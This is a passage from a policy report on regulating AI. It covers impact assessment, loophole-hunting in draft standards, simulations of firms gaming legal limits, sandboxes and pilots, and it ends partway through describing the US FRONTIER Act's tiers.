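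A law could limit vague promises by requiring every framework to name the dangerous abilities it tests for, the result that would stop a release, and the person with authority to stop it. People disagree over who should set such requirements and how strict they should be. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* defends SB 53's focus on disclosure because it leaves room for experiments while giving the state information. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from an advocacy group that favours stronger rules, calls for federal agencies to have the power to set and enforce minimum safety measures.

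California chose not to give a regulator that kind of power. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, an earlier version of the bill would have let the attorney general make rules, but the final version only has the state's Department of Technology recommend changes to the legislature. This protects companies from sudden new demands, but closing a loophole requires another law.

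ARI has the better argument for a few requirements that are easy to check, such as reporting every test result. Writing detailed testing methods into law is riskier, as the short life of SWE-bench Pro suggests. An agency that can update its requirements reduces this risk.

Incident reports are harder to game than tests because they concern what happened in use. But they allow their own version of null compliance, since a developer that reports no incidents may have a safe model or may not be looking for problems. Penalising companies for the number of reports would encourage them to look less, so regulators should penalise them for concealing an incident or reporting it late. Regulators can compare the reports with what customers, outside researchers and whistleblowers tell them. They should also send test reports through their own system to find out whether anyone receives them, as New York's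 auditors did with the hotline.

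## Official impact assessment and its record

Loopholes and unnecessary costs are easier to remove from a draft than from a rule that companies have already adapted to. Governments examine drafts mainly through impact assessment, comparing a proposed rule with its alternatives and estimating what each would cost and achieve. The method has a long record, mostly from environmental and workplace rules, but many AI safety standards never go through it.

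### The procedure

Suppose a government is considering a yearly outside audit for every company that sells software for ranking job applicants. A full assessment would have eight parts:

1. Officials state the problem, for example that the software wrongly rejects qualified people who have no way of finding out.
2. They fix the baseline. If 1,000 companies sell such software and 400 already pay for an equivalent audit, the rule adds costs for only 600.
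3. They list the options, including doing nothing. One alternative might be to audit only products that screen more than 10,000 people a year.
4. They estimate the costs and benefits of each option. At €30,000 per audit, the full rule would cost €18 million a year. If 150 of the 600 companies have products above the limit, the narrower rule would cost €4.5 million.
5. They work out who bears the cost. An audit would take 10% of the revenue of a company that earns €300,000 a year, and almost none of a large company's.
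6. They consult companies, job applicants and others with a stake in the result.
7. They publish the analysis so that outsiders can check it.
8. They submit it to reviewers who didn't write the rule.

The order varies, and review often comes before publication. An assessment can improve a rule most by comparing options. If the largest products screen nearly all applicants, the narrower rule would provide most of the benefit for a quarter of the cost.

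### Three systems and the standards that escape them

The European Commission follows its own Better Regulation Guidelines. *Speed Over Substance* (2026), by the free-market think tank network EPICENTER, explains that they cover impact assessment, consultation, scrutiny and later evaluation. A Regulatory Scrutiny Board of Commission officials and outside experts reviews the quality of the analysis in draft assessments, not the merits of the policy. Its opinion can be positive, positive with reservations or negative. A negative opinion normally sends the assessment back for more work.

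American federal review covers rules that agencies write under existing laws. The White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs reviews significant rules and can return them to the agency. Agencies must prepare a detailed analysis when they expect a rule to affect the economy by at least $100 million a year. A rule for frontier developers can easily fall below that threshold because it covers so few companies. The reporting rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed in 2024 would have required an estimated 5,000 hours of work a year, or $1 million at $200 an hour.

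The Regulatory Flexibility Act of 1980 also requires federal agencies to analyse how their rules affect small businesses and to consider cheaper alternatives. An agency can skip this analysis if it certifies that a rule won't significantly affect a substantial number of small businesses. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Methods of Estimating the Total Cost of Federal Regulations*, the sum of agencies' estimates probably understates the total cost of federal regulation, partly because agencies don't put a monetary value on every rule.

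California requires a Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment when a state agency's rule would have an economic impact above $50 million in a year. The agency must consider jobs, investment and innovation as well as direct costs, and the state's Department of Finance comments on the analysis. The estimate for California's rules on automated decisions came from this procedure.

The three systems leave large gaps:

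| Type of standard | European Union | US federal government | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Commission assesses major proposals, but later amendments usually escape | Escapes | Escapes |
| Agency or Commission rule | Assessed if effects are significant and the Commission has a real choice | Reviewed if significant | Assessed above $50 million |
| Code of practice | Escapes | Escapes unless an agency rule adopts it | Escapes unless an agency rule adopts it |
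| Technical standard | Escapes | Escapes unless an agency rule adopts it | Escapes unless an agency rule adopts it |
| Industry commitment | Escapes | Escapes | Escapes |

California's SB 53 therefore needed no such assessment, although a much less important rule from a state agency might have. The Congressional Budget Office does estimate certain costs of federal bills, and committee staff in California estimate what a bill would cost the state, but neither has to weigh a bill's full costs against its benefits.

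The gap is most serious for European technical standards, because a company that follows a cited standard is presumed to comply with the law. The Commission could ask standards bodies to send a short estimate of costs and expected safety benefits with each draft, which would take far less time than writing the draft itself.

### Tests for small businesses and competition

The EU's small-business test has four steps. Officials identify the businesses a proposal would affect, consult the small ones, measure the effect on them and look for ways to reduce it, such as simpler forms or a longer deadline. The test suits the rules for high-risk AI, which cover many small software companies. It could miss the effects of a law on frontier models, because hardly any small companies train them. Officials would also have to consider small companies that build on other developers' models or sell to cautious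 banks.

The OECD's competition checklist concerns the market as a whole, whatever the size of the companies in it. It has four groups of questions, and a "yes" to any of them means that officials should look more closely and consider a less restrictive rule. Suppose a law bans the release of any model above a compute threshold until a licensed auditor approves it, but gives models already on sale two years to get approval. The answers might be:

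| Does the rule... | Answer | Possible change |
|---|---|---|
| limit the number or range of suppliers? | Yes, because a newcomer can't sell its model without approval | Set a deadline for the auditor's decision |
| limit suppliers' ability to compete? | Yes, because new models bear a cost that older ones avoid for two years | Apply the duty to all models on the same date |
| reduce suppliers' incentive to compete? | Possibly, if established developers license the auditors or learn about rivals' release plans | Have the state license auditors and keep plans confidential |
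| limit customers' choices or information? | Fewer models at first, but more information about each | Publish results in a common format |

The second answer conflicts with "grandfathering", a common way of reducing burden by exempting existing products from a new rule. The European Commission promises to consider grandfathering systematically in *A Simpler, Clearer and Better Enforced EU Rulebook* (2026), its plan for reforming EU lawmaking. Grandfathering saves companies from refitting old systems, but it also gives them an advantage over newcomers, so officials should run the competition test on the exemptions as well as the duties.

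The checklist won't show that a rule is too weak. If every model passes the audit in a day for $1,000, the audit hardly harms competition, so most of the answers are "no" even if the audit detects nothing.

### How accurate past estimates were

Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson made the best-known comparison of predicted and actual regulatory costs in *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (1999; journal version 2000). They found 25 environmental and workplace safety rules for which a regulator had estimated the cost in advance and somebody had later studied the outcome in detail. Most were American federal rules, four were Californian and three came from other countries. They counted an estimate as accurate if the actual figure fell within the regulator's stated range, or within 25% of the estimate if the regulator gave a single figure.

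| Estimate | Accurate | Too high | Too low | Undetermined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction in pollution or exposure | 10 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Cost per unit of reduction | 7 | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| Total cost | 5 | 12 | 2 | 6 |

These counts are from the 1999 version, whose abstract gives six underestimates of total cost, while its table and text give two. With either figure, regulators overestimated total costs more often than they underestimated them. Even if all six undetermined cases were underestimates, there would be 12 overestimates and eight underestimates.

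The sample isn't representative, because few rules get a detailed follow-up study. Eight of the 25 rules used economic incentives, such as tradable pollution permits, although rules of this kind are rare. Regulators overestimated costs for seven of those eight. For rules from the two main federal agencies in the sample, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, estimates of unit cost were too low about as often as too high. Most AI safety duties tell companies what to do instead of setting a price or issuing tradable permits, so it would be a mistake to assume they will cost less than predicted.

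A later EPA working paper, *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?* (2011), reports that most studies find overestimates more common than underestimates, and that the ratio of predicted to actual cost is generally above one. But the average ratio can be above one even when predictions are right on average. For example, if a regulator predicts €100 million for each of two rules, and they cost €50 million and €150 million, the predicted total is correct, but the ratios are 2 and 0.67, which average 1.33.

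### Why estimates err in both directions

Cost estimates are often too high because companies find cheaper ways to comply. In the 1970s, American officials setting a limit on a toxic chemical in beef estimated that one level would force farmers to destroy at least 17,000 cattle. They chose that level based on the estimate, but farmers took precautions and had to destroy only three cows. An AI developer might similarly automate a safety test that experts now run by hand. Regulators usually leave such improvements out of their estimates because they can't predict them and often have to show that companies can comply with existing technology.

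Estimates can also be too high because regulated companies supply most of the data. *Do Regulatory Agencies Overestimate the Compliance Costs of Their Regulations?*, a public comment to the White House budget office, points out that a company that wants a weaker rule has a reason to exaggerate its costs. However, a company that hopes a rule will hurt its competitors has a reason to understate them. Agencies also sometimes soften a rule just before adopting it without updating the estimate, which leaves the published cost too high.

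Some rules cost less than predicted because companies didn't comply. Spending under a 1976 standard for coke ovens was far below the estimate, mainly for this reason. Companies in New York City have probably spent little on bias audits too, given how few published one. Comparing only predicted and actual spending makes such rules look cheaper than expected, although the public also got less protection.

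Other errors make estimates too low. In three assessments of hazardous waste rules, the EPA left out waste such as batteries and fluorescent lamps because it wasn't sure the rules would apply to them. The rules did apply, and the agency later exempted this waste, saving an estimated $200 million. An AI regulator that guesses wrong about which products count as "high-risk" would make the same kind of mistake.

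Indirect effects are the largest omission. Harrington and colleagues list disrupted production, managers' time, discouraged investment and slower innovation among the costs that agencies don't normally count. Some models of the whole American economy put the long-run cost of regulation 30% to 50% above direct spending. The comparison of the 25 rules covers only direct costs, so it can't show whether agencies got these effects wrong or settle a dispute over whether an AI law would delay products or drive away investors.

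### What the EU assessed before the AI Act

In its 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act, the Commission compared several options, including a voluntary label, separate rules for each sector, and requirements for either high-risk systems only or every AI system. It chose requirements for high-risk systems, with voluntary codes for the rest. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board rejected the first version and approved a revised one in March 2021.

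The assessment considered effects on safety, fundamental rights, society and the environment as well as money. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) restates the assessment's total for high-risk systems as at most €100 million to €500 million a year for compliance, plus about €100 million for verification. These figures assumed that harmonised standards would be available.

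The Commission's proposal had no separate duties for general-purpose models. ChatGPT appeared 19 months later, and Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then added such duties during the negotiations without an assessment comparable to the Commission's. Europe's rules for the most capable models therefore have some of the least official analysis behind them.

Negotiators also added a duty on companies to ensure that their staff understand AI. It applied to nearly every organisation that supplies or uses AI, however low the risk. The Commission later proposed replacing it with a duty on governments to encourage training. An earlier assessment might have shown how many companies the duty covered.

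Parliament and the Council agreed in 2016 to assess the impact of their substantial amendments when they considered it appropriate and necessary. The European Commission says that Parliament has stopped doing so and that the Council never started. It wants both to estimate costs with a simple method, such as the Standard Cost Model. The Good Lobby, a campaign group, objects that crude cost estimates could quietly change how Parliament makes law. That concern is fair if costs are the only figure reported. For the duties on general-purpose AI models, a Standard Cost Model estimate would have included the hours spent on documentation but not the value of preventing an accident.

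### The assessment behind the 2026 postponement

The Digital Omnibus on AI postponed most of the high-risk rules by 16 months and those for AI inside regulated products by 12 months. It did so partly because standards were late and partly because some countries had not yet appointed the authorities to enforce the rules.

The Commission published no separate impact assessment for this proposal because it considered the amendments technical, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing from Parliament's research service. Yet the Commission's own rulebook calls for an assessment when it has a choice between policy options, and it had such a choice here. It proposed to start applying the rules once standards or other guidance were available, with a final deadline. It could instead have proposed a shorter delay, or the fixed dates that a technology trade association wanted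 and that the final law uses.

The staff working document took the place of an assessment. Its estimate of the saving from the delay depends on a survey of companies that had pledged to apply parts of the Act early, which received 44 responses. One question asked how much compliance costs would rise without harmonised standards:

| Expected increase | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Over 80% | 20% |
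| 50% to 80% | 13.33% |
| 20% to 50% | 26.67% |
| No figure given | 40% |

From these answers the European Commission derived an average increase of 34%, and applied it to the costs from 2021:

34% × (€100 million to €500 million + €100 million) = €68 million to €204 million a year

The 34% average seems to assume that every company that gave no figure expected no increase. Using 80% for the top group and the midpoints of the other two ranges gives 34% only if the remaining 40% of respondents count as zero. Excluding them would raise the average to about 57% and the saving to between €113 million and €340 million. The share of respondents in each group also suggests that only 15 or 30 companies answered the question, so at most 18 gave a figure. The respondents may have answered honestly, but many companies wanted a delay, and these answers were the main evidence for its value.

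The largest estimated saving came from dropping the duty to train staff. The Commission assumed, based on judgment rather than a survey, that the duty cost each of 222,750 companies an average of €1,000 a year beyond what they would have spent on training anyway. This produces €222.75 million, between half and three-quarters of the package's estimated savings. If the true average were €300, the saving would be about €67 million.

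Commission staff paid much less attention to what the public would lose. They concluded that the amendments would not change the Act's effect on safety, because the same systems and requirements remained covered. But the requirements cannot prevent accidents during the 16-month delay. The Act also largely exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the rules begin, unless their design changes significantly, so a later start exempts more systems. The staff accepted that the delay could hold back the protection of fundamental rights, but called this proportionate without estimating how many people it would affect.

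*The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus*, from the Jacques Delors Centre, a Berlin think tank, criticises the wider package's savings estimates as one-sided and warns that looser rules could entrench large foreign technology companies. The criticism of the estimates is justified. Some postponement was still reasonable, because companies would otherwise have had to guess what the law required. The published analysis can't show whether postponing by 16 months was better than postponing by eight, or whether temporary guidance would have been enough.

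The Commission has skipped impact assessments for other EU proposals on grounds of urgency. The European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission’s compliance with its ‘Better Regulation’ rules* (2026) found maladministration in how the Commission prepared proposals on corporate sustainability, migrant smuggling and farming. In the sustainability case, Commission departments had less than 24 hours, over a weekend, to comment on the draft. The decision doesn't cover the AI omnibus, but it is relevant to any future AI proposal declared urgent.

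The Commission has since promised more assessments and published criteria for urgency. One criterion is a "political context creating a need for urgent action", which could describe almost any proposal. The Good Lobby (2026) points out that the scrutiny board can't judge whether a claim of urgency is justified. In the most urgent cases, the Commission may publish its analysis up to three months after adopting the proposal, when legislators may already be negotiating.

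### Why burden is easier to assess than capture or gaming

Official assessments usually take a rule's text as given and assume companies will follow it. This is a sensible way to count hours and fees, but it works badly when companies can change the rule itself or change their products to escape it.

Suppose officials expect a testing duty to cover 20 companies at €5 million each, for a total of €100 million. Eight companies then redesign their models to fall just below the threshold, so spending on tests drops to €60 million. A later review of costs would show a €40 million saving, even though eight models went untested. Those eight may be the most dangerous of the 20, since developers of dangerous models had the most reason to avoid a test.

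Capture is even harder to include, because the consultation that supplies the evidence also lets industry influence the rules. Harrington and colleagues cite a study of American water pollution rules from the 1970s in which companies submitted most of the comments and nearly all of those on specific limits and costs. Environmental groups commented rarely and in general terms. The limits became looser between the first drafts and the final rules. The companies may have corrected real mistakes, so this doesn't prove capture, but the agency heard little detailed evidence from anyone else.

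A weak rule also tends to look good when officials can measure its costs but not its benefits. Suppose one safety test costs €1 million per model and finds 90% of serious faults, while another costs €100,000 and finds 20%. Replacing the first with the second saves €900,000 per model, and if officials put no value on the missed faults, their assessment would show only that saving. They can avoid this by reporting the expected number of missed faults next to the cost, even if they can't express those faults in euros.

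The European Commission now says rules should be "difficult to abuse or circumvent". The tools it suggests include national enforcement authorities, investigative powers and advance notice of national laws. These could help catch violations, but none requires anyone to search a draft for loopholes, as adversarial reviewers would. Outside assessments can have the same limit. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) scores what countries' AI policies provide on paper and explicitly does not estimate whether enforcement succeeds.

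Officials could start by replacing the usual assumption of full compliance with three cases, in which, say, 100%, 70% and 40% of the companies the rule is meant to cover remain within its scope and comply. If the benefits disappear at 70%, the draft needs more work, even if its cost estimate is accurate.

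## Adversarial review, simulation and pilot trials of draft standards

Estimating a draft's benefits at 70% or 40% compliance shows how much the public could lose through its loopholes, but not where the loopholes are. A government can look for them by asking people to read the draft as a hostile company would, by simulating companies that learn, or by having real companies try the draft out. These methods have a much shorter track record than official cost assessment, and some are better for assessing burden than gaming or capture.

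### Reading a draft as a cost-cutting company would

In an adversarial review, people who didn't write a draft play a company that wants to comply as cheaply as possible. The idea comes from computer security, where "red teams" attack a system to find its weaknesses. Yew and colleagues cite an earlier exercise of this kind, by Neil Chilson, on California's SB 1047. The three conditions Yew and colleagues give for avoision (the conduct is lawful, defeats the law's intent and saves money) are a good way to screen the reviewers' ideas.

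Suppose a draft standard says that a trained person must review every ranking by hiring software before the employer rejects anyone. An employer with 10,000 applicants a year expects each review to take five minutes. At €30 an hour, that comes to €25,000 a year. The reviewers think of four ways to pay less:

| Employer's idea | Lawful? | Defeats the intent? | Saves money? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record reviews that never happened | No | Yes | Yes |
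| Stop ranking applicants and use the software only to schedule interviews | Yes | No | Perhaps |
| Have a trained person approve each ranking in five seconds | Yes | Yes | Yes, about €24,600 a year |
| Run the software abroad and pay people there €60,000 a year to turn its rankings into "their own" decisions | Arguably | Yes | No |

Inspectors can deal with the false records, and the employer that gives up automated ranking has done nothing wrong. The five-second approval meets all three conditions, so the drafters need to rewrite the clause.

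The foreign office fails the filter only because it costs too much. An employer with 100,000 applicants would pay €250,000 for reviews and could save €190,000 by using a foreign office, if the office cost the same. Reviewers should therefore run the filter for large companies as well as small ones. Yew and colleagues suggest that companies might try something similar under the EU's AI Act, although a recital extends the Act to systems whose output is intended for use in the EU.

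A minimum review time wouldn't help much, because a reviewer could leave the page open and do something else. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) warns that checklists may make compliance simple without reducing the risk, and discusses testing whether oversight works. For instance, the standard could have an outside body insert 100 wrong rankings a year and require the employer's staff to catch at least 80. The drafters should then check whether employers could game this clause too, since employers would choose obvious errors if they were allowed to pick them.

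Two teams working separately can roughly estimate how many loopholes they have both missed. Suppose Team A finds 12, Team B finds 10, and six are on both lists. Team B has found half of the loopholes that Team A found. If it has also found half of all the loopholes, there are 20 in total. The teams have found 16 between them, so about four remain. The true number remaining is probably higher, because a subtle loophole is likely to escape both teams.

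The people who are best at finding loopholes may prefer to keep them secret. A lawyer who could sell advice on a loophole to 50 clients at €2,000 each would give up €100,000 by reporting it for a €5,000 reward. Retired practitioners and academics would give up less income by reporting what they find.

An adversarial review can find loopholes in a draft standard, but it can't show how many companies will use them. An imaginative team may find so many that closing them all would make the standard longer and more burdensome than the problem justifies. Drafters should start with the loopholes that would save companies the most and leave the public worst protected.

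### Tracing changes between drafts

Yew and colleagues leave lobbying and standards-setting out of their taxonomy, so their filter won't detect capture. Reviewers can check for it separately by comparing successive drafts, linking each change to the party that asked for it and examining who gains.

A committee might revise a draft so that a developer "should", rather than "shall", retest a model after any change. Its records might show that two large developers asked for this, arguing that retesting after trivial repairs wastes money. Their reason is good, but it doesn't justify making all retesting optional. "Shall retest after any change that affects the model's answers" would meet their objection and keep the duty. When a change goes further than the reason given for it, the reviewer should ask the committee why.

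The review should also cover requests that the committee rejected. If companies asked for 40 changes and got 30, while consumer groups asked for 10 and got 2, the difference deserves an explanation. It doesn't prove capture, since the consumer groups may have asked for much bigger changes.

Adversarial review of European AI standards may have to start outside Europe. Lewis, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2025) explain in *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* that the European committee JTC 21 can adopt standards directly from the international bodies ISO and IEC, which have worked on AI since 2018. Europe's consumer groups and small companies may have even less influence in those bodies than in JTC 21. A clause could therefore reach JTC 21 after the most important changes to it have been made.

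Outsiders also need to read the text, but standards bodies normally charge for their documents. The EU's Court of Justice has ruled that there is an overriding public interest in free access to harmonised standards, but ISO and IEC responded with a legal challenge. Free access to the final text still wouldn't show who changed the drafts.

Even a complete record can miss a company's influence, because the company can make its request in private or persuade a more sympathetic organisation to make it. A recorded request may also have had no effect, because the committee already wanted the change. Tracing can provide some of the evidence of industry action that Carpenter and Moss require to establish capture, but someone still has to show that the change harmed the public.

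### A simulation of companies that learn

Reviewers who read a draft standard clause by clause can't easily predict how companies will copy each other and how regulators will respond. *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (Xufeng He, 2026) models a market of 80 firms that learn by trial and error where a legal line lies.

Each firm has a risk score, and the law sets a limit that starts at 0.58. In each of 240 rounds, a firm chooses one of seven strategies, from doing more than the law requires to openly breaking it. Every strategy has a cost and a level of harm, in arbitrary units. Ordinary compliance has a cost of 0.145 and a harm of 0.06, while aiming for a score just inside the limit has a cost of 0.042 and a harm of 0.165. Over time, firms favour the strategies that have earned them the most after penalties and damage to their reputation, and they sometimes copy profitable competitors.

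The main measure is the share of firms just inside the limit:

share just inside = number of firms for which 0 ≤ (limit − risk score) ≤ 0.045, divided by 80

The author ran each type of rule 30 times and averaged the later rounds. A "clear" rule here is one precise enough for a computer to apply.

| Type of rule | Share just inside | Harm to consumers |
|---|---|---|
| Vague, never updated | 0.367 | 0.175 |
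| Clear, never updated | 0.411 | 0.202 |
| Clear, with ordinary updates | 0.409 | 0.194 |
| Clear, with updates, randomised audits and a check on outcomes | 0.380 | 0.177 |

Making the rule clear raised the number of firms just inside the limit from about 29 to 33, because firms could find the limit more easily and staying close to it was profitable.

The regulator would have seen a bigger change than occurred, because it observes only a noisy estimate of each firm's risk. A clearer rule makes that estimate more precise, so more firms appear to be near the limit even if none has moved. The share of firms that appeared to be near the limit rose from 0.281 to 0.403. A real regulator that digitised a rule and then found firms clustered near the limit could easily mistake better measurement for gaming.

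With ordinary updates, the regulator changed the limit or the audit rate when it noticed more harm or clustering. Harm fell from 0.202 to 0.194, but many firms moved to the new limit, and the share just inside it fell by only 0.002, which could be chance variation between runs.

The last design made audits partly random and added a check that could trigger action when a firm seemed to be causing harm, even if it was inside the limit. Compared with the clear, fixed rule, this reduced harm by 0.025 and the share of firms just inside the limit by 0.032, without increasing the expected number of audits.

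The outcome check reduced harm much more than the random element did. Removing the check raised harm from 0.177 to 0.197, while removing the random element raised it only to 0.179. A version with neither feature but a third more audits had harm of 0.196, little better than the version without the outcome check. Auditing more often doesn't help much if auditors check only whether a firm is within the limit.

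Despite these gains, harm under the best design was about the same as under the vague rule, so the extra features did little more than undo the damage from making the rule clear. The number of audits stayed the same, but the regulator intervened more than twice as often, which would cost a real agency money. These results aren't a good argument for vague rules, because the model leaves out courts and differences in the quality of firms' legal advice, both of which matter more when a rule is vague.

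The study is a preprint by one author, who acknowledges inventing the costs and harms to make the mechanism visible. The cheap strategies near the line were also more harmful than ordinary compliance, so unsurprisingly, profit-seeking firms did more harm once they could find the line. More runs would make the averages more precise but no more realistic. The model can show that certain assumptions are enough to produce clustering and that updating a limit may not stop it, but it can't predict how many AI companies would game a particular law. A fair test would be to calibrate the model to French labour law and see whether it reproduces the cluster of firms that declare 49 employees.

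The result about outcome checks also depends on the regulator being able to see the harm. A regulator could measure how often hiring software rejects qualified people. But for a model that might help someone make a biological weapon, the first visible harm could be the disaster the law was meant to prevent, so the check would have to rely on near misses and incident reports.

### Policy prototypes

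In policy prototyping, companies and others try out a draft rule before it becomes law. Meta's Open Loop programme partnered with the governments of Estonia and Malta to do this with the European Commission's proposal for the AI Act. Andrade and Zarra (2022) report on the first part in *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Over three weeks, 62 people from 53 companies answered questions about selected articles of the proposal. Of these companies, 42 had fewer than 50 employees and only four had more than 250.

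Most participants found the provisions clear and feasible. The main exception was a requirement that training data be "free of errors" and "complete", which they thought unrealistic. One company pointed out that data complete for one purpose would no longer be complete if someone used the system in a new setting. Large datasets nearly always contain mistakes, so a company that took the clause literally could not have complied. This makes the objection convincing whatever the participants' motives.

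The trial also exposed a possible loophole. The proposal gave most duties to the "provider" of an AI system and fewer to its "user". Of 48 people who answered a question about this, 45% disagreed that the two were always clearly distinct. For example, if a hospital buys a model and retrains it on its patients' data, the hospital and the seller could each claim the other is responsible.

The data clause shows why tracing changes requires dates. Open Loop recommended revising "free of errors" and "complete", and the final Act requires both only "to the best extent possible". But the European Parliament had already drafted similar wording, and participants in the trial were asked what they thought of it, so the similarity between the recommendation and the Act doesn't show that Meta softened the law.

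Open Loop's weakness is that participants didn't have to comply with anything. Most of the 45 respondents said they would assess their systems' risks even if the law didn't require it, but saying so didn't commit them to doing it. One participant doubted that companies would do such voluntary assessments in a structured way.

Other trials have been closer to real compliance work. *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop led by Ooms in which companies, civil society groups and technical experts drafted compliance documents for human oversight. Participants had trouble with the vague legal requirements but also valued the flexibility. Deckenbrunnen and colleagues question whether such workshops can be held on a large enough scale.

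*Engaged AI Governance* (2026) followed what one company did in the eight weeks after a workshop on the AI Act. Logging the system's activity fitted what its developers already wanted to do. Telling users that they were dealing with AI mostly meant documenting an existing practice. Technical documentation was an added burden. One company's experience is weak evidence about others, but cost estimates need this kind of information for their baseline, and officials usually have to guess it.

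### Regulatory sandboxes and trial audits

In a regulatory sandbox, a company develops or tests a product for a limited time under a regulator's supervision. *AI regulatory sandboxes* (Marcelin, 2026) traces the idea to British financial regulation in 2016. The AI Act requires each EU country to set up a sandbox or join one. These sandboxes come too late to test the Act as a draft, but they can test the guidance and technical standards still being written.

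Spain's AI sandbox was the first to operate. It opened in 2025 with 12 high-risk systems, and 11 had completed it when it closed in June 2026, according to *Government successfully concludes Europe's first artificial intelligence sandbox* (Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation, 2026). Its main product was 16 practical guides to the high-risk rules, which companies outside the sandbox can also use. The Spanish regulator, AESIA, announced them in *Support guides for compliance with the AI Act published* (2025). The 11 completions are weaker evidence of success than the guides, because they don't show whether the products became safer or whether the companies would have managed just as well alone.

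Bundesnetzagentur's *AI regulatory sandboxes* describes a German pilot that simulated a sandbox under realistic conditions, launched in May 2025 with a final report in March 2026. Such a simulation can reveal problems in the procedure before companies depend on it.

Companies can also game the sandboxes themselves. The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026) explains that participants may use the documentation from a sandbox to help show that they comply with the Act, and Marcelin warns that companies might choose the least strict sandbox. If one country asked for 20 tests and another for five, a company that wanted the paperwork more than the advice would apply to the second. The exit report offers only limited protection, because the company and the regulator draft it together and both would like to report a success.

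A trial audit checks whether a standard is precise enough to enforce. Gallese, Billa and colleagues describe a 2023 competition at the University of St. Gallen in which interdisciplinary teams assessed real AI systems against the AI Act before it became law. Such an exercise is most useful to drafters when two teams audit the same systems independently.

Suppose they audit 20 systems and agree on 14, or 70%. That sounds good, but if each team passes half of the systems, they would agree on 50% by chance alone. The usual correction divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible:

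(70% − 50%) ÷ (100% − 50%) = 0.4

The two teams' rate of agreement was only 40% of the way from chance to perfect agreement. If most of the disputes concern one clause, the drafters know which one to rewrite. But two teams can also agree because they both miss the same fault, so the organisers should plant faults in some of the systems.

### Volunteers, sponsors and good behaviour

Companies that volunteer for a trial are probably more willing to comply than those that don't. If 50 of 500 companies volunteer and 90% of them comply, officials might expect 90% compliance across all 500. If only half of the other 450 would comply, overall compliance would be 54%.

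Because of this bias, a trial with volunteers is much better at finding unworkable clauses than at showing that a standard will work. If willing companies say they can't meet a requirement, reluctant ones are unlikely to do better, but a regulator learns little about reluctant companies from seeing willing ones comply easily.

Volunteers can still exaggerate a problem to get a weaker rule. Andrade and Zarra acknowledge that their participants may be biased because the Act would probably apply to them. Most joined by personal invitation, and Meta offered some advertising credits for taking part in a later phase. Several sold AI governance tools and may have had the opposite interest, since detailed rules create customers for them.

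Meta's sponsorship is also a reason for caution, because the company develops AI and had an interest in the Act. Meta publicised the results in *Testing the EU’s AI Act’s Effectiveness With the Open Loop Initiative* (2023), by Andrade and Zarra, who worked on AI policy for the company. According to Open Loop, the programme has since tested the British competition authority's principles for AI.

However, the recommendations don't read like a simple wish list, since one is to have enough qualified officials to examine companies' technical documentation, so that the documentation doesn't become a "paper tiger". The sponsor's greatest influence may have been over the questions. Participants discussed whether they could meet the requirements, but not whether the people affected by their systems thought the requirements were strong enough. A government could correct this by paying for the trial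 itself, or by letting a consumer group write half of the questions.

A company in a sandbox also knows that the regulator is watching, so it may assign its best engineers to the project. The AI Act protects participants from administrative fines if they follow the sandbox plan and the regulator's guidance in good faith. This encourages them to be open about what they find difficult, which helps in measuring burden, but it also removes much of the reason to hide anything, so a sandbox is a poor place to look for gaming. A regulator could learn more by testing the same product without warning a year later, when the company has gone back to its ordinary staff and budget.

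### Staggered and randomised introduction

Applying a standard to some companies before others creates a comparison group that a pilot with volunteers can't provide. Suppose a new testing duty will cover 200 makers of hiring software. The regulator randomly picks 100 that must comply this year, and the rest must comply next year. At the end of the first year, the regulator tests all 200 products itself.

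Suppose a regulator pilots a new duty with 200 companies and finds serious faults in 30% of the products not yet covered and 15% of those that are. The 15-point gap is about 2.6 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. If the figures are 30% and 25%, the gap is smaller than its standard error, and the regulator can't tell whether the duty had any effect. Even 200 companies may therefore be too few to detect a modest benefit.

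Drawing lots also has drawbacks. Companies in the early group may object that their competitors have a year's advantage, and the duty doesn't protect the public from companies in the late group during that year. Some companies in the late group will start preparing early, which makes the duty look less effective than it is. The method is easiest to justify when the regulator couldn't inspect everyone in the first year anyway, or when it wants to compare two versions of a duty, such as a long form and a short one.

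State laws on frontier models are already taking effect at different times, but this won't produce a similar comparison because the same few developers sell their models in California, New York and Illinois. A company that changes its practices for one state will probably change them everywhere.

With so few developers, a regulator would do better to randomise its checks, choosing by lot which new models to retest without warning. Like the repeat measurements in Gujarat, these retests would show how far the regulator can trust the reports it receives, but not whether the law had made the models safer.

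## A worked assessment of a proposed US frontier AI law

There are too few developers of the most capable models for a randomised trial, but legislators can still apply most of the other methods to a draft law. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill on catastrophic risks from these models, is a useful example because it combines audits, licensed verifiers, several thresholds and a limit on state laws.

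Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). It had 11 co-sponsors by mid-November, as Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the next Congress convenes on 3 January 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers, and Trahan is rewriting the bill, perhaps without Obernolte, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). She published an outline of her changes on 19 November but had not released a full text by the end of the month. This section therefore assesses the July text, though the outline shows which of its weaknesses she wants to fix.

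### What the bill requires

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) divides developers into three tiers, each with all the duties of the tier above it in this table:

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP | Publish a report on each new frontier model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
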